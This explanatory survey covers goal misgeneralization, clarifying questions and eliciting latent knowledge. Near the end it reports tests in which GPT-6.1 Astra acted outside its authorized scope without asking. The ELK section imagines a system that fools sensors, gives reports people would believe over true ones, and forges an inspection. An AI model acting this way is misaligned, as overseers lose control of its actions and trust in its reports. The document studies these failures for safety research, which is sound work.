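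However people choose among the hypotheses, they have to add information that is not in the training data. Teney and colleagues point out that their photographs of activities, with the same labels, could have been used to train a system to recognize places. A person can easily say that the label "climbing" refers to what someone is doing and not to the rock behind them. But when people can't judge the disputed cases correctly, their labels will favour whichever hypothesis makes the same mistakes.

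## Agents whose training leaves the goal open

Training can leave an agent's goal open, just as labelled pictures can leave a rule open. An agent that learns the wrong goal may then pursue it with all the skill it acquired in training. The best-known experiments on this problem use CoinRun, a video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" always earn the same amount.

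### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, a term they took from Rohin Shah and colleagues. It means that an agent in new conditions competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training data.

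The agent scored poorly because the two goals had always earned the same reward in the training levels. It was still skilled enough to reach the end without dying or getting stuck. The reward function was also correct. If the agent had been exploiting a badly written one, it would have scored highly on it.

To make the distinction formal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent is heading for some goal $R$, or it is following some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes. Averaging over the possible goals and rules, with prior weights $\eta$, gives

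$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$. This definition was tested on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the path was above 99.9% for paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence for CoinRun comes from the agent's behaviour.

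Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere, although it had never seen one in the other 80% during training. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues varied the reward's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

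Even when an agent's behaviour is clearly wrong, it can be hard to tell which goal it has learned. The CoinRun agent had an *actor* that chose its actions and a *critic* that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, even though both had learned from the same rewards. A designer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have mispredicted its behaviour.

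In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fit both "yellow" and "line" as the goal, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designers meant. This is a *goal-level ambiguity*, or uncertainty about which outcomes the system should bring about. Here it coincides with a *feature-level ambiguity*, or uncertainty about which property of the input the rewards depend on.

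In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as if they were the goal, when they were only a means to the reward.

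### Concept extrapolation

A designer who knows about an ambiguity can vary the training levels to address it, while *concept extrapolation* aims to deal with ambiguities that nobody has anticipated. Stuart Armstrong, whose radioactive burrito example appeared earlier, was working on it at the company Aligned AI when he gave the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022).

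The idea grew out of what Armstrong called *model splintering* in 2020. A concept that works well in familiar conditions can split into several when conditions change. On the CoinRun training levels, a single concept of success covers both touching the coin and reaching the end, but it splits in two when the coin is no longer at the end. Similarly, a system that learned to prescribe medicine from data about adults might have several ways to extend what it learned to a baby.

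*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines concept extrapolation as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from one context to a more general one, and argues that AI alignment requires it. The procedure resembles DivDis, the two-headed method from the previous section, except that the competing hypotheses are ways of extending the system's goal. One answer from a person can then settle what the goal means in many cases, whereas an ordinary label settles only one.

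Aligned AI released a benchmark called HappyFaces to test part of this process. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others carry "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one that goes by the expression and one that goes by the word, without being told which combination any unlabelled image shows. It can average 75% without learning to read expressions, because if both classifiers go by the word, one will always be right and the other will be right half the time.

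The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the proportion of unlabelled images in which the expression and the word conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, far below the 50% or so that suits DivDis, Aligned AI reported 92.5% accuracy for a then-unpublished method of its own. This is useful because conflicting cases are often rare in practice. But the benchmark has exactly two features, both easy to see, whereas outside a benchmark the number of features is not given in advance. Knowing that there are two, an algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled images to identify the two familiar groups, and get the two classifiers from the two ways of pairing these with the unfamiliar groups.

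### Choosing between two rewards in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied Aligned AI's approach to an agent. Its system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), started with examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations from the ordinary levels. Each example contained the last two images from the game and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mainly right, received no rewards, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with the earlier examples and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

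To choose between the two candidate reward functions, a person would look at two pictures, one scoring highly under each, and pick the one that showed success. The paper describes this choice hypothetically, so the experimenters, who knew the intended goal, presumably made it themselves. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, scoring itself with the chosen function. A "prudent" version skipped the person's choice and maximized the average of the two rewards. Averaging is less cautious than the pessimism described earlier, which would judge each outcome by the lower reward.

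Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels. They also tested a simple program that moved right and jumped at random, to estimate how often an agent would get the coin by accident:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, coin reward chosen | 71.70% |

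The standard agent did only 3.6 percentage points better than the simple program, and the full ACE agent did 16.2 points better. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of the levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were deaths. They also report no agent that practiced on the same levels with moved coins but used the other reward function, so some of the gain may have come from the practice. Practice alone is less likely to explain one level they show, in which the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

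This evidence is promising but not very independent. Two of the five authors worked for Aligned AI, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the test from the paper. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation", but their evidence is one game with one known ambiguity between two goals.

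### Asking after the mistake

An agent might also notice that it is uncertain and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the first agent's next action. Five versions of the first agent asked whenever their choice of action seemed uncertain, for example when even the most probable action had a low probability. Each experiment used 1,000 levels with moved coins.

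Any amount of help improved the results, but the agent asked for it at the wrong time. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Moving the coin also hardly changed the agent's overall uncertainty. With a threshold that would have led to requests on 20% of time steps in training, it asked on very nearly 20% of time steps in the new levels.

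An agent can be confident in its actions while pursuing the wrong goal, because its action probabilities reflect only the goals it learned in training. Suppose the character has just passed a coin. An agent whose goal is the coin would go left with probability 95%, and one whose goal is the right-hand end would go right with probability 95%. A learner that gave the two goals equal weight would go left or right with probability 50% each. Its *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, would be 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If the learner had only the second goal, its entropy would be about 0.29 bits, no higher than if the coin weren't there. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a single policy, which need not give weight to both goals.

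Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learned what training observations looked like and made the agent ask for help when a new observation was too different. Applied to the raw images, it barely outperformed the methods based on action probabilities, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, but they found no correlation between the coin's appearance and the requests. An agent that asked at random times did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the methods based on action probabilities. Random requests probably helped because many came early in a level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

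To find out how much better a method could do, they trained two systems to decide when to ask, directly on levels with moved coins. Both far outperformed all the other methods. The one that received the raw images asked on 11.4% of time steps with the coin visible and never without it. The other received only the original agent's internal features and asked on 6.1% of time steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

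Trinh and colleagues suggest that the original agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. In training, an agent that ran to the end got the reward whether or not it recognized coins. Their suggestion agrees with the finding that the coin made no difference to the critic. But Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the moved coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some effect on its behaviour. A system that learned to ask near ledges is indirect evidence of what the features contain. A method that relies on these features can't detect a moved coin if they contain too little information about coins.

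*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison by the same group. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand control to an expert, using 23 methods in 19 environments, including arcade-style games and simulated robot tasks. The agents had no contact with the expert during training. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Among policies trained directly on the test conditions, those that could see the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

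These results show that knowing when to ask is difficult in general, but they provide little evidence about mistaken goals. For example, the CoinRun test in this comparison switched from easy levels to hard ones without moving the coin, so an agent that failed a hard level may have had the right goal but lacked the skill. The theorems about mentor-calling agents avoid part of the difficulty by assuming a suitable measure of similarity between situations. In CoinRun, that measure would have to treat two nearly identical images as very different if only one contained the coin.

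### Training where the goals differ

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed the training levels instead of having the agent ask. Their method relies on regret, measured here against the best possible policy for each level. For policy $\pi$ and level $\theta$, where $V$ is expected reward,

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

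Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 levels out of 1,000. A policy that always goes to that corner gets an average reward of 0.999, so training that comes within 0.001 of the best possible average may end with that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average can still pursue the wrong goal after training.

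In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize this worst-case regret. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese somewhere else, where the mouse's regret is 1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels.

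Choosing levels with high regret works better than choosing those with the lowest reward. An adversary that minimizes reward could pick mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them because every policy fails there. Regret in those mazes is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret doesn't pick them.

The experiments used three small maze games and varied the share of training levels that separated the goals. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% to produce the right goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest method edited existing levels to make new ones and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level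 in 100,000.

Exact regret can rarely be calculated outside such simple games. A more practical approach estimates the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has achieved there. With this estimate, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The levels that separated the goals contained few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high reward in them by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, and the adversary neglected those levels. When the training levels never separated the goals, the level-editing method succeeded only if its edits could create levels that did.

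Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward function is reliable in these unusual levels. That is reasonable for cheese in a maze, but it means someone has already resolved the ambiguity about what the agent should do. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the adversary can't calculate regret until someone decides which object should be rewarded. If the designers' reward function gave credit for anything yellow, minimax regret would train the agent to collect gems reliably. The researchers acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there, as ACE did on a small scale.

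The successes with CoinRun and the cheese also depended on a visible difference between the goals and on levels that showed the difference. ACE had 50 levels with moved coins to learn from, and the maze generator could put the cheese in other places. A person could choose between ACE's two rewards by looking at two pictures, because the coin was on the screen. Other pairs of goals would be harder to separate. For instance, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that seeks whatever makes the game register a coin would behave identically wherever the coin was, unless the second agent could make the game register a coin without getting one.

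## Language models that ask what the user meant

The classifier in the tank parable had only photographs to learn from, and no information that people care more about tanks than about brightness. A language model has broad knowledge of human concepts from training on an enormous amount of text. It can often list competing interpretations of a few examples or a short instruction, while the 2016 proposals had to search for them. For example, if someone says they enjoy articles about tennis, the model can ask whether they follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve.

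To find out what a user meant, a language model has to recognize that the request is ambiguous, ask about it, and respect the answer. Some models do one of these well and another badly.

### Inferring the task from a few examples

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) tested people and models on sentences that a rule could classify by either of two features. Suppose "The hawk is in the canyon" has the label X and "The director is in the museum" has the label Y. The rule could depend on whether the subject is an animal or a person, or on whether the location is outdoors or indoors. "The hiker is in the meadow" distinguishes the two rules, since its label is X if the location matters and Y if the subject does.

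In one experiment, 96 people and a range of models each saw 20 such sentences in turn, guessing each label before seeing it. After the first sentence, each new one has an even chance of separating the two rules. The probability that an ideal learner is still unsure after $n$ sentences is therefore $1/2^{n-1}$, or one in 16 after five. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the people but did much worse than an ideal learner would. It was a large model with extra training on human feedback, and neither size nor feedback was enough by itself.

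Training on ambiguous examples also helped. Tamkin and colleagues took a large model without the feedback training and trained it further on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the six tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. The same amount of training on unambiguous examples produced no improvement.

After showing the two best models 20 sentences, the researchers asked them to name the category that determined the labels. The models sometimes succeeded, especially with religious leaders and proper nouns, but mostly struggled with the other categories, even when they were classifying the sentences well. These models are now several generations old, but the result is still a useful caution that a model can use the right rule without being able to state it, so its own account of the task may be unreliable.

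A language model may also settle an ambiguity without mentioning it. In another test, text-davinci-002 had to write commands that create online storage for a company's users. Both examples it was given had Japanese names and used a data centre in Japan. For new users with other names, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes switched, far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. One more example with a name of the same national origin made it almost perfectly consistent. A single question would have resolved the ambiguity, but the model produced a command without asking, and a user could easily overlook the choice of location in a long command.

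### Choosing examples to ask about

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) studied whether prior knowledge helps a model pick good questions. It used *uncertainty sampling*, in which a model requests labels for the inputs where its most probable answer has the lowest probability, retrains, and repeats. On the original Waterbirds pictures, an image model pretrained on a large collection of photographs disproportionately requested labels for the few birds on mismatched backgrounds, although nobody had told it that backgrounds were a problem.

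On one dataset, a pretrained model's final accuracy on a balanced test was 11 percentage points higher with uncertainty sampling than with randomly chosen labels, and uncertainty sampling matched the random method's final result with a fifth as many labels. The gains were smaller on other datasets, such as 2 points for detecting people in photographs where people usually appeared with buildings. Networks without pretraining got no benefit from uncertainty sampling, and sometimes did worse.

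*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that uncertainty-based methods fail when the data contain misleading correlations. A model that has learned the correlation is confident in many of its wrong predictions, so it never asks about them.

The weighted model from the tank example suggests how both findings can be right. If $a$ is now the weight of the bird and $L$ the weight of the background, the model gives "water bird" these probabilities:

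| Weights | Water bird on water | Land bird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background equal ($a = 2$, $L = 2$) | 98% | 50% |
| Mostly background ($a = 1$, $L = 3$) | 98% | 88% |
| Background only ($a = 0$, $L = 4$) | 98% | 98% |

In the second row, the model is confidently wrong about the land bird but less certain than it is about the matching picture, so uncertainty sampling would request a label for the land bird first. In the third row, uncertainty sampling has no basis for choosing between the two pictures. Pretraining may help because it makes a network less likely to ignore the bird altogether. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate the combinations of bird and background much more easily with features from a pretrained network than with those from an untrained one. As with diversification, though, the unlabelled pictures must include some exceptions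 that can be chosen for labelling.

### Questions in words

A language model can ask for more than labels. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The model asked yes-or-no questions, open questions, or questions about invented cases. The experiments involved 388 participants, who each had five minutes. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

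Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. The interviews produced better final predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three domains, although the difference in the stealing-bread domain could have been due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

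Asking about concrete cases can help because people may not notice an ambiguity until a case exposes it. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the participants' written paragraphs than with no information about the person, though the difference may have been noise. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) similarly reports that users of online shopping agents often didn't mention preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against them.

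GPT-4 chose its questions based only on a prompt to ask informative ones. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) instead had models reason explicitly about possible solutions and choose the question with the highest expected information gain. A question provides no information if its answer would be the same under every candidate solution. This method worked better than reasoning about the questions alone. It resembles query by committee, except that the language model generates the candidate solutions that serve as the committee.

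The committee may still lack the interpretation the user intended. It may also consist of variations on one idea, and then the questions will only refine that idea's boundary. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models problems with a known, finite set of valid explanations. The models could keep producing valid explanations, but as the set grew larger or more complex, they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the set. Broad knowledge makes it easier to find rival hypotheses but does not guarantee a complete list.

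### Whether coding agents ask

Software engineering provides most of the recent evidence on whether agents ask without a researcher arranging the interview. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started with 500 well-specified problem reports from real software projects and had GPT-4o write shortened versions that omitted important details. An agent received either the full report or the shortened one, and could question a simulated user who had the full text. The team counted a question as missed if the agent got the shortened report and didn't ask within its first three turns, and as unnecessary if it asked about a full report. They varied the prompt from a neutral one, which merely allowed questions, to one that called questions critical to success:

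| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Unnecessary, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Unnecessary, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With stronger encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 became better at distinguishing the two kinds of report. Llama asked about nearly everything, so its questions are not evidence that it recognized missing information. Qwen never asked, even though it could write useful questions. In another experiment, where the researchers required the models to ask questions, Qwen obtained more information than any other model.

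Requiring models to ask questions improved every model's success on the shortened reports, by up to 74% relative to working without questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. These figures may be optimistic because real users could be less cooperative than the simulated one. The test may also understate the need for questions, since some models could have seen these public projects in training. Qwen sometimes filled in missing details from its own knowledge.

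The models in that study are no longer current, but deciding when to ask remains difficult. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide often miss necessary questions. An older method samples several programs and asks wherever they behave differently, but it asks many unnecessary questions, presumably because programs can differ in ways that don't matter to the user. CONTRA looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour and filters out the unnecessary ones. With agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the three other methods in the comparison.

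Agents also ask for clarification in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. By Anthropic's classification, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Others were to get test results, passwords or approval.

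This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is uncertain, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data come from one company's product, and Claude itself did the classifying. The data also don't show how many ambiguities the agent missed, since counting them would require knowing what each user meant.

### What changes how often they ask

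Whether a model asks depends on the kind of information missing, as well as on the prompt and the difficulty of the task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running software systems. The agents asked more readily when the instruction didn't identify its target, such as which of several failed jobs to restart. They could see the candidates, so the question was obvious, whereas a question is harder to form when no list of alternatives is visible.

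How often a model asks can depend as much on the surrounding software as on the model itself. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in another program, OpenCode. The researchers conjecture that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes asking a more obvious option. They also found that agents that stopped without acting rarely refused outright, and usually either asked a question or silently left the task undone. Counting every stop as a request for help would therefore overstate how often agents asked.

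Training can make agents ask for clarification more often, but how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which was trained to seek clarification, did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those where the instruction was already complete. Other methods that asked about as often differed considerably in accuracy.

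### What asking costs users

Every question takes time to answer, and users can't answer some of them. In the Ambig-SWE tests, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen asked about six, and they gained a similar amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about details of the code that a typical user wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it asked questions, an average of 75 compared with 65 without them.

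*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports how much human time a group of agents needed. While translating six programs between programming languages, the agents raised 125 issues for the user. Another agent, acting on the user's behalf, resolved 96 of them, mostly routine matters such as formatting and temporary errors. The remaining 29 took the person about five minutes each, or nearly two and a half hours in total, and ten of these were to clarify the task. An agent acting for the user saves a lot of time on routine matters, but on a real ambiguity it would be guessing what the user meant, just as the first agent would.

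Many users prefer to correct an agent as it works. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 coding sessions, found that developers rarely specified tasks fully at the start and refined their requests along the way. This is reasonable when a mistake is easy to see and undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, but a correction would come too late for those.

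### Respecting the answer

A model that asks a good question may not use the reply. When Qwen learned from the simulated user which files to change, it often still searched the code for them. It solved 52% of the problems where it had this information and 55% of those where it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen may have asked for file locations on harder problems, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw the repeated searches in its records.

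Ignoring a limit on what the agent may do is more serious. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in these tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope and sometimes continued without asking permission. This behavior concerns whether a system respects what its users have authorized, and does not by itself show a failure to detect ambiguity.

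Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute separate the two more clearly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In those cases the model had already recognized the limit, so the problem was motivation, and better ambiguity detection would not have stopped it. The tests were simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently if it suspected this.

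## Eliciting latent knowledge as a choice between hypotheses

Asking a person resolves an ambiguity only if the person can answer correctly, which is harder when an AI system understands the situation better than its supervisors do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research.

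In the SmartVault example, an AI system runs a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The system uses a *predictor*, a model that predicts what a camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond while a picture in front of the lens shows it still on its pedestal, and people would rate that video highly too.

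To predict this video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, since otherwise it would have no basis for predicting a diamond on camera after the real one had gone. In that sense it "knows" what happened, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in this sense.

The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on scenes where people are sure of the answer, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and people would easily notice any tampering.

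### Two reporters that fit every label

Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents as true into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator checks those variables for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

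| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | There | There | There |
| A thief carries it off on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a crude drawing | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a perfect image | Gone | There | There |

The training set contains only scenes like the first three, so both reporters fit every label. More labels of the same kind would not reduce this underspecification.

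If people confidently mislabel even one training scene, the simulator reproduces the mistake and fits the data better than the translator does. Avoiding any mistake in a billion labels would require an error rate below about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this may be achievable, for instance by training AI critics to point out how a label might be wrong and discarding the doubtful labels. They focus on perfect labels because even then the two reporters fit the data equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a language model, that training it on answers with no mistakes doesn't favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes.

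### Asking about the disputed scene

Applying the methods described earlier would mean training both reporters, finding a scene on which they disagree, and asking a person about it. They disagree on the perfect image, where the translator outputs "gone" and the simulator outputs "there". The person sees a diamond on the screen and answers "there". The enumeration algorithm would then eliminate the translator, and DivDis would keep the simulator.

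Asking people to label more scenes would not help. If the predictor is right about the world and the simulator is right about how people would answer, the two reporters disagree only where people are mistaken. Every label for a disputed scene therefore favours the simulator. With the 16 labels usually used in DivDis, the simulator would match all 16 and the translator none. Random labelling mistakes would do much less damage because they would not all fall on the disputed scenes.

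The assumption that fails here is that the answer to a query comes from the correct rule. Realizability still holds, since the translator is in the hypothesis class and fits every training label. A KWIK learner that abstains receives the target's label, but in the vault the label is a human belief that the system's own actions may have made false. The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor have the same weakness, since a mentor who relies on the camera is not guaranteed to avoid every trap.

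Someone could install more cameras or walk into the vault. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want safety to depend on them, because a capable enough system might fool them all. The system might even incapacitate the visitor and write the inspection report itself.

### Better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a case where that method would produce a dishonest reporter. In most of their cases, the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it.

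The builder might have the person who operates the vault label the scenes. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them to fool an observer. The observer checks a few other flaws and finds nothing wrong, but the operator knows what happened and labels the scene "gone". That label counts against a reporter that imitates the observer, but not against one that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. The second reporter could match the labels as well as the translator does, and fail only when the tampering depends on something no person knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors.

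AI assistants could teach people more of what the predictor has learned. The breaker accepts that the assistants are honest but objects to the cost. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might be much cheaper than training one that can also explain why. A solution to ELK should add little to the cost of training the predictor, since developers might otherwise skip it. Within that limit, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed people will be wrong about whatever they still don't understand.

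The builder could also search directly for the changes to people's own Bayes net that would most improve their predictions, a speculative method called *imitative generalization*. But the best net might have no variable for "diamond", so people who adopted it could predict the video accurately and still not know how to label it. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching human concepts to such a model *ontology identification*, and most of their report is about it.

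Each improvement in the labels rules out one human simulator but leaves another, which imitates the better-informed labellers.

### Why simplicity may favour the simulator

Training can also penalize a reporter for how it works. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator if the predictor is simple enough, because the translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. A more complex predictor can make the translation larger without changing the size of that model, so the penalty could then favour the simulator.

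Suppose that a model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits to describe and covers 10,000 concepts. If the predictor represents the world as familiar objects, translating each concept might take 100 bits, or 1 million in total, which makes the translator simpler than the simulator. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, each concept might take 10,000 bits, or 100 million in total, and the simulator is simpler. Training the reporter to answer only one question, such as where the diamond is, doesn't remove the problem, because translating even one concept could be arbitrarily complicated.

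A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, since a translator for a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables may have to examine many of them. However, the translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the beginning. The translator might therefore be faster if the training scenes made that reasoning hard enough. The breaker has to assume that the scenes don't, and Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computation time more promising than one on complexity.

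To discourage a reporter from relying on what a person would see, the builder could also penalize it for using variables computed late, since the simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. This penalty can fail if a thief makes the camera show a diamond permanently and only then decides whether to steal the real one. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still undecided. A reporter that answers as early as it can would therefore answer "there", even if the thief goes on to steal the diamond.

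Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose a harmless-looking pattern of actions leads to tampering 49% of the time and to a successful defence of the diamond 1% of the time. The camera then shows a diamond in about half of the scenes. People who don't understand the pattern give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each, so when they see a diamond they consider the two equally likely. The simulator therefore gives each an average probability of about 25%, but almost never reports both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator's answers don't have this strong negative correlation, so penalising this correlation would favour the translator.

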